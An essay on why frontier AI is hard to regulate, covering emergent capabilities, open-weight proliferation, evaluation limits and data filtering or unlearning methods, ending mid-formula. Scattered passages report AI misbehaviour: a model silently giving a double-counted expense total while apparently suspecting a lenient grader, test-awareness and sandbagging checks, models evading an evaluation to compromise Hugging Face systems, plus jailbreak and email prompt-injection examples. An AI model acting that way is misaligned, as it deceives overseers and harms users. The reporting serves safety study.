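# Why frontier AI is hard to regulate when capabilities grow unplanned and open-weight models spread

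## The regulatory problem and the argument behind it

Frontier AI regulation is the effort by governments to limit the harm that the most capable AI models could do. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The same model can draft contracts, translate, write software and answer chemistry questions. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps programmers fix them but also helps criminals exploit them. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause severe harm, such as the ability to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Regulators would like frontier models to lack such capabilities or, failing that, to keep them away from people who would misuse them. Both aims are hard to write into law, largely because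 of how developers build and release the models.

### From training data to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, typically trying to predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Its scale is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations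 (FLOP). Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers choose the data and the objective, but they do not directly code abilities such as translation or programming.

In the third stage, developers refine this base model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images for a model meant to help hospitals. They also reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, which is how they train a model to refuse harmful requests. They alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications. In the fourth stage, they build a product around it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Release and then monitoring come last.

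A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from using a dangerous capability or a user from accessing it. Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are part of the model's weights. Others are external and run on the developer's computers. These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block those classified as dangerous. The developer can also monitor for abuse and close users' accounts. Someone who runs a private copy of the weights can leave the external safeguards off.

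This is why it matters how a model is released. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and controls the service through which people use it, whereas anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, now come from China.

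Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with a licence that places few limits on users. Meta's Llama models are not open-source by this definition, because Meta restricted their use and did not release the training code. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that open weights let people with the right equipment run the model, while open source lets them build a similar one. Older policy papers often use "open-source" for any freely downloadable model, so much of the argument about open-source AI is really about open weights.

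Openness has benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention developers who adapt models to neglected minority languages, researchers who could never afford to train their own, and users who can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The Cato Institute goes further and argues that the greater risk at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty.

### Why product approval fits badly

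To keep dangerous products off the market, governments already require some firms to demonstrate safety before they sell anything. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving frontier models in a similar way, describes two American examples. An aircraft maker brings a design to the Federal Aviation Administration, the two work out tests of load, extreme conditions and flight, and the agency approves the design once the prototypes pass. A drug company studies dosing and toxicity, then runs trials on thousands of patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes six to ten months to review the results.

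The method depends on knowing what the product is for. An aircraft carries people or cargo, and a drug treats a condition. *AI Model Registries* (2024) points out that official registers of medical devices, pesticides, clinical trials and chemicals all require a statement of intended use, so officials know what risks to look for. European product law also considers intended use. Under the draft EU rules that *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) discusses, an authority could recall an AI system whose risks went beyond what is reasonable for its intended purpose or its foreseeable conditions of use.

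*AI Model Registries* gives "This model generates strings of text based on prompts" as a sample entry for a frontier model's intended purpose. The entry is accurate and may be enough for a register, but it gives an inspector almost nothing to test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain what evaluators lose when a model has no specific task. A system that scores loan applications has a clear task and limited inputs, so an evaluator can check its predictions against past cases with known outcomes and expect another evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no such task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that are only weakly connected to real work. Even a test for one specific danger can miss it. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite researchers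 who got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus on uses and their effects, and mostly avoid regulating the model itself. A hiring tool, a legal assistant and a writer of children's stories raise concerns that have little in common, even if all three use the same model, and many fields already have their own law. Rules for the model itself, they argue, would be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This is persuasive for a biased hiring tool, where an employer can be held responsible, but less so for a biological weapon, whose maker belongs to no regulated sector. Wang and colleagues also call for constraints along the whole chain that leads to a harm, which would include screening orders for synthetic DNA. Much of the dispute is about whether such defences outside the model are enough.

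Product law also relies on recalls. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained a poisonous compound used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, but the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. A model's weights are a single computer file, and inspectors cannot collect every copy of it. *Certified Safe* treats obtaining that file as equivalent to having trained the model.

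### Three problems that feed each other

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the first full account of why frontier AI is hard to regulate. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most relevant source in the field, though the two papers have two authors in common. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes three problems.

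The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them. A model's overall error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular abilities improve less smoothly. Anderljung and colleagues point to several language models that improved quite suddenly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge a debate about whether such jumps are real. Nobody can test a general model on every task it might perform. Its abilities also keep changing after release, as customers fine-tune it, connect it to search engines and calculators, or discover that telling it to work step by step produces better answers.

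The deployment safety problem is that developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm. Users can jailbreak a model by finding wordings that get around its refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send out its owner's private data when it reads the message. Better engineering might fix some of these problems, but whether an output is harmful often depends on circumstances the developer never sees. A model that can write a company's internal announcements can also write propaganda. Nearly every attempt to block bad uses therefore hinders good ones too, which the paper calls the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff".

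The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is cheap, so many more people could misuse a model than could have built it. Anderljung and colleagues describe how capabilities spread through publication, theft and reproduction, and they give examples. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, a technique known as distillation. They later withdrew their model over cost and safety, but left the code public. About two years passed before another group published a model comparable to AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins. Anderljung and colleagues warn that these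 cases are not necessarily typical.

Each problem makes the others worse. A developer who does not know what a model can do has to design safeguards against capabilities that nobody has found yet. The developer is also unsure how closely to guard the weights, and may find out only after somebody has published or stolen them. Once copies circulate, people can strip the safeguards, and any capability discovered later is already available to criminals and hostile governments. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation must apply during development, at release and afterwards. They propose safety standards, duties to register and report, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licensing. They suggest using a very large amount of training compute, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, as an initial indicator of which models to cover.

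When they wrote, they judged that no model in use yet appeared to have capabilities as dangerous as those they feared, but that judgement is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

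That article's main complaint is instead that the American companies warning of these dangers are losing their commercial edge to cheaper open-weight rivals and would benefit from rules against open weights. In an interview with Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the safety views are sincere but still sees a conflict of interest. The 2023 paper is open to the same suspicion because of where some of its authors worked. An interested party can still be right, and outsiders can check most of the claims behind the case for regulation.

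### The argument in five premises

Set out as an argument, the difficulty runs as follows.

1. Developers neither choose nor foresee all of a model's capabilities.
2. Limiting a dangerous capability often makes the model less useful.
3. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards in them.
4. Other developers soon match what the leaders can do.
5. A rule binds only those within its maker's reach.

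The conclusion is that no single rule both prevents dangerous capabilities and keeps the useful ones available.

Together, the premises create problems for three rules a lawmaker might try. If the lawmaker bans building models with dangerous capabilities, developers cannot check whether they comply until the model exists, and perhaps not fully even then. Cautious developers would remove useful abilities along with the dangerous ones. The lawmaker could instead permit the capabilities and require safeguards. That may work for a closed model, whose developer stays in control, but not for an open-weight model once a user has fine-tuned the refusals away. A ban on publishing weights would solve this problem within the country, but it would mean giving up everything that researchers and small firms do with open models, and it would work only until a developer in another country published something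 as capable.

The conclusion does not rule out combining several rules, or adopting a rule that only delays the spread of a capability while defenders prepare. Much of the material for the argument comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who were arguing in favour of regulation.

Most of the premises are empirical, so evidence could overturn them. Read literally, the first is nearly trivial, since no one could list everything a general-purpose model can do. The version that matters is about dangerous capabilities. It would be false if, over several generations of models, developers announced before training which dangerous capabilities each model would have and independent testers then found no others. The premise about usefulness would be false if developers could routinely remove harmful knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, without making the model less useful to vaccine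 researchers. One success would not refute it, because the premise is about what often happens.

The third premise makes two claims: published weights cannot be recalled, and users can always remove the safeguards. The first follows from how easily people copy files. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The second is an experimental question about tamper resistance, the amount of further training it takes to undo a safeguard or restore a removed capability. It would be false if undoing a safeguard took as much training as creating the capability did.

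The capability lag measures how soon others catch up. It is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A lag that stayed at several years would refute the premise, especially if it held for dangerous capabilities and not just for general test scores.

As worded, the fifth premise is nearly a definition of jurisdiction. The factual question is how far a government's reach extends in practice. Bengio and colleagues mention firms that move abroad to escape strict rules, which reduces that reach. A government can reach further if it controls something that foreign developers or users need. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The premise would matter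 much less if governments enforced an agreement that covered every developer able to build a frontier model.

Measurement won't settle how much usefulness to give up for safety. People who accept all five premises could still disagree about policy. Someone who shares the Cato Institute's priorities could decide that governments should leave open weights alone and put their effort into defences, while someone more afraid of a single catastrophe could want the strictest rule available, even knowing that it won't stop everything.

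## Capabilities that developers did not plan or foresee

The first premise, that developers neither choose nor foresee all of a model's capabilities, combines three claims. Developers may fail to predict a capability before training, fail to detect it in testing, or get one they never intended. Each can happen without the others. A company may expect its next model to be better at hacking without wanting it to be, or may set out to build a strong chemistry model and misjudge how strong it is. If developers predict badly, regulators have little information for applying rules before training, and if developers test badly, regulators have the same problem at release. If capabilities can develop unintentionally, a developer can't keep a model harmless just by leaving dangerous subjects out of its training tasks.

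### Predicting a capability before training

Developers can forecast a model's training loss well. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gave the piece that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that piece is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. The training loss is the average over all the text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have seen this kind of loss fall smoothly across more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. The fall is smooth partly because the loss is an average. Very little of the text involves three-digit addition, for example, so a model could go from very bad to excellent at it and barely change the average.

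Wei and colleagues plotted test scores against training compute for several families of models and found that some abilities did not improve steadily. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at about 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models.

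Developers can misjudge what a model needs to gain a capability. Word in Context tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when shown a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame, and they suggested building a model of similar size with a different design. Google later used about eight times as much compute to train PaLM, a model of broadly the same design as GPT-3, and it scored above chance.

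The main objection came in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. According to Quanta Magazine, the three researchers rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence a model got right, and found gradual improvement where the usual score showed a jump.

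Suppose, for example, that a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that each step independently has the same chance p of success. The chance of completing the task is then p²⁰.

| Success per step | Average number of steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 of 20 | about 1% |
| 0.95 | 19 of 20 | about 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 of 20 | about 82% |

A slight improvement in a model that already gets most steps right looks like a jump from useless to reliable if testers count only finished tasks. Testers could also easily mistake the weakest model for one with no ability at all, because if they gave it 50 such tasks, they would have a 56% chance of seeing no success.

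Regulators need to know whether an AI system can complete a whole task. Software that completes only 16 of the 20 steps needed to break into a hospital's network does not get in, so the danger can increase suddenly even if success on each step improves gradually. If success per step rises smoothly, however, a developer could get advance warning by measuring it in small models and extrapolating to work out when the whole task will become feasible.

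Predicting success on a whole task from a forecast of accuracy per step is hard because small errors compound. On a 20-step task, a forecast of 95% accuracy per step predicts 36% success, but if the true accuracy is 97%, the success rate is 54%. Real tasks also rarely divide into independent steps of equal difficulty, and a capable model can notice a mistake and go back. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an attempt at this kind of conversion on a word-unscrambling test. Two partial-credit scores tracked the number of exactly correct answers poorly, and the paper concludes that converting even a perfect forecast of one of them into exact answers would be "too noisy to be useful".

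Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose test scores were flat. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise, and some of the jumps they found were on multiple-choice tests, where partial credit is not the issue. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

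A smoother score can also measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose two models ignore the question and choose among four options that are equally likely to be correct. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option equal probability scores 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, though it is no better at answering the question. I think this is a valid criticism of one of the metrics that made emergence seem to disappear, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the 20-step task.

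Irregular progress is common on ordinary tests too. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the training loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in set-up also affected the results, and one test of common sense showed a regular trend in one group's experiments but an irregular one in another's. Lourie and colleagues used the usual method, which counts a task as predictable only if its scores closely fit one simple type of curve, so a better method could raise the 39% figure.

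Chance affects how capabilities emerge as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On tasks that require a model to handle longer inputs than it saw in training, performance jumped suddenly with scale for some seeds and rose smoothly for others, because the runs fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. If frontier models behave similarly, a developer who can afford only one full-size run can't know beforehand which group it will fall into.

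*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that forecasting can improve. Small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extrapolate, so the researchers make the test easier by degrees. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that fail without it, and extra help has much the same effect as extra scale. The researchers can therefore model accuracy as a single S-shaped function of β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the three β values are fitted to the data. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

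Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict how a model with a thousand times more compute would score on a set of school mathematics problems. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, the new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

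This weakens the claim that nobody can foresee jumps. But the method needs a test to add hints to, and usually worked solutions as well, so it can't be used for a capability that nobody has thought of. For a known danger such as designing a pathogen, writing the solutions would itself be hazardous. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending the method to long tasks that a model does on its own, which account for much of the concern about cyberattacks, but their results cover only mathematics and exam questions.

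### Detecting a capability in a finished model

Once a model exists, a developer can test it directly, but the results give only a lower bound on what it can do. Building a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, proves that the model can build exploits, while a failure shows only that it couldn't do so with the instructions, tools and time it was given.

Better prompting can show that a model is more capable than earlier tests indicated, but sometimes only if the model is large. Wei and colleagues found that in one family of models, asking a model to write out its reasoning helped with mathematics problems only when the model had been trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. A tester who had tried this technique only on smaller models would have had good reason to dismiss it.

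Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the American developer released in July 2026, reports that the model did better on a test called ExploitBench when it was told to keep trying. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, and earns up to 16 "flags" for its progress. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 flags when left alone, and 10.14 when the testing software told it to continue each time it stopped early. More computation at the time of use can also improve results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacked simulated networks with Opus 5, expected that more computation would probably have improved the model's results. Anthropic calls drawing out a model's full scientific ability "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers.

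A high test score can also overstate what a model can do. The model may have seen the answers in training, or may do well on short exercises but badly on real projects. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, the company's stronger model for biological and cybersecurity work. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. In one attempt, it dropped the requirement to avoid binding to the second protein and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced nothing.

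Anthropic treats this as evidence that Opus 5 is the less dangerous model for developing new biological weapons. It may be, but three runs is a very small sample, and the lower-bound problem applies here too. Opus 5 failed mainly because it got stuck checking its own work. Better instructions, or software that cuts the checking short, might fix that, and a determined user would have more than two attempts.

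Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI development, reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked the necessary skills. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two, so the tasks can no longer rule out that ability. Passing them doesn't prove that a model can replace a research team, and Anthropic now relies largely on its staff's experience with the model, which outsiders can't easily check.

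A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate of such evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. The UK AI Security Institute's results for Opus 5, which Anthropic reproduces in the system card, suggest that counting what a model writes about being tested does not capture all of this awareness. In one set of tests, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 9.8% of cases. But when the institute asked it to tell real usage records from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7. The institute warns that models may act on this awareness without writing it down.

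Anthropic found a possible example when it used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases. While auditing expenses, Opus 5 detected that two rules counted the same receipt twice, and its written reasoning included a plan to mention the overlap. The tool's output at that point included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model's final answer gave the double-counted total without comment. The tool's translations are uncertain, so the phrase may not accurately reflect the model's internal reasoning.

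Most of this evidence is about how models behave rather than what they can do, and a model can recognise a test and still do its best. The danger for capability testing is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic reviewed 850 records from its biology, cyber and AI research tests of Opus 5. An automated grader flagged 18 as at least slightly concerning, and in 16 of those the model had turned down a way to gain points because it seemed like cheating. Anthropic found no sandbagging that would have changed its results, though it describes the review as lightweight.

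OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how long it can take to detect a dangerous capability, even when the developer is looking for it. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, based on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

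OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the material in training, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and in the process it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

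OpenAI had published the first version of its policy in December 2023 to prepare for such capabilities, but it had no reliable way to predict that Astra would have them. Staff were already using Astra when the first warning came, and OpenAI then had to pause internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a finding that delays its product.

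### Capabilities that nobody aimed for

Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributes to the model becoming more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them.

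The system card reports results from two tests. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, a model searches open-source software for flaws and tries to exploit them. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier model had found in the browser and tries to produce a working exploit.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
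| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both Opus 5 and the previous Opus model, so the improvement between them is better evidence of unplanned capability growth than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic emphasises. The number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 in one generation. That closed most of the gap to Mythos 5 on that test, even though exploitation is supposedly a weakness of Opus 5. The weakness may also depend on the test, since the UK AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks.

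A plausible explanation is that finding a flaw is part of ordinary programming, and Opus 5 became much better at programming. Building an exploit takes more specialised skill, which may be why a gap remained. But Mythos 5 may differ from Opus 5 in size, data and much else, so nobody can attribute the gap to the missing cyber training alone. Avoiding cyber tasks also doesn't remove everything about security from the training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models, any of which could have included some of the relevant knowledge.

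Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's account. Anyone with enough access can rerun a public test such as ExploitBench, and the UK institute's tests partly check the overall level of ability. Nobody outside the company can easily verify what Anthropic left out of the training. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself, and on another exploit test, ExploitGym, the model under test judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw.

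Anthropic has reasons to present Opus 5 favourably. It tells customers that the model does not advance the frontier in risky capabilities, and the model's large gap behind Mythos 5 supports that. The claim that cyber ability rose without cyber training is somewhat more believable because it is more awkward for the company, which is in effect admitting that avoiding such training did not keep the ability down. However, a developer could also use such a claim to present a predictable result as an accident. Company judgements can also change quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about incidents in cyber tests.

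### What developers can foresee and choose

The strongest objection to the premise is that overall progress is fairly regular. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes models as highly predictable in the general sense that they improve with scale, even though nobody can determine in advance which abilities will appear and when. Indices that combine many tests show the same regularity over time. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, for example, were both on the long-run trend line of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of tests into a single number. A regulator could reasonably extend that line to estimate roughly how capable models will be in a year.

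However, the trend can change. Anthropic's index began to rise faster with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and Opus 5 was above the old trend too. The index also doesn't show the differences that matter most here. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error, yet Mythos 5 produced full Firefox exploits in 88.4% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

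Developers have more control over new abilities than the word "emergent" suggests. They decide how much compute to spend, what data to use and which tasks to reward. Wei and colleagues note that better data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale. A company that trains its model to be an excellent programmer should expect it to get better at hacking too. Before Astra, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical in its policy. A developer that can plan this way can also prepare its security and tests before training starts, and a regulator can reasonably ask it to. It is much harder to justify asking for an accurate list of what the finished model will be able to do, since neither Anthropic's index nor its decision to avoid cyber tasks would have led anyone to expect 99 exploits where the previous model had managed 2.

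## Limiting a dangerous capability and what it costs

A developer that expects or finds a dangerous capability can limit it in four ways. It can keep the model from learning the capability, remove it after training, block people from using it, or withhold the whole model. The second premise is that such limits often make a model less useful. How much less useful, and for whom, depends on the limit.

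| Limit | Who loses something | How the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Never teaching the capability | Everyone who wants the model for related work | Train the model further on the missing material |
| Removing it after training | The same people, plus users in neighbouring fields that the removal damages | Go back to a saved copy of the original weights |
| Blocking its use | Users whose requests a classifier flags, rightly or wrongly | Switch the block off, for everyone or for approved users |
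| Withholding the model | Everyone outside the company, for every purpose | Release it |

### Keeping the capability out of training

The obvious way to limit a dangerous capability is to delete documents about the subject before pre-training. But dangerous passages often sit inside harmless documents, so a filter that catches nearly all of them also discards a lot of useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous material. Only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

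In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their method has four steps.

1. They label a sample of text with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They pick out 600 medical features. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them, or if it activates one and stands next to a token that already counts as medical.
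2. They train a small classifier on these labels. It reads text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security.
3. They run the classifier over the whole training corpus to mark the medical tokens.
4. During pre-training, the model learns nothing from trying to predict a marked token. In one version of the method it can still read the marked tokens as context, and in the other a placeholder replaces them.

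Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to only about 30 times less compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

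The results depend heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but then the model gets worse at everything else.

Shilov and colleagues assume that some labels will be wrong. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines that knowledge to a part of the network that they can delete. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer (1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in their main experiment). On text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, training changes only the reserved part. On text that is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. They train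 as usual on text with an uncertain label. After training, they delete the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

SGTM still works when some labels are missing because the reserved part becomes specialised. After a while, even unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. They left about 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, or 20%, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

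In the main experiment, researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, it retained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. Training was 5 to 6% less efficient. If that figure held for a frontier model that cost $300 million to train, the lost efficiency would be worth about $15 million to $18 million. The model also lost some knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It did worse in those fields than a model trained without biology articles, but better than one trained without articles on any of the four subjects.

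The two methods differ in how easily a developer can get the removed capability back. With SGTM, the developer can save a copy of the model before deleting the reserved part and offer that copy to trusted users, so a single training run produces two models. After token filtering, the developer has to train the model on the missing material, which Rathi and Radford expect to be reasonably efficient.

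It is hard to know how far these results apply to frontier models. By the usual rule of thumb, the 1.8-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly 1/250,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as an initial indicator of which models to regulate. The trends are encouraging, since token filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and with SGTM a smaller share of unlabelled knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

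Rathi and Radford also give reasons why the trend might reverse. Larger models learn more from each example, so a very capable one might pick up a dangerous ability from the few passages that filtering misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool. Labelling requires a model that understands the subject better than the new one will, and a developer at the frontier may not have one. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Biology made up about 4% of their training text, probably far more than dangerous material does in practice. Both groups mainly tested knowledge, measuring how well models predicted text or answered questions. A skill such as breaking into a network may depend much less on having read particular passages.

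### Removing it after training

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a finished model can try to make the model forget it, which is called unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. To avoid publishing anything truly dangerous, the researchers asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as the research that would come before making a new virus.

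RMU works on the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and collects two sets of text, one about the dangerous subject and one about ordinary subjects. Li and colleagues used biology papers and code-related documents for the first set and Wikipedia articles for the second. RMU then trains the model to reduce

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

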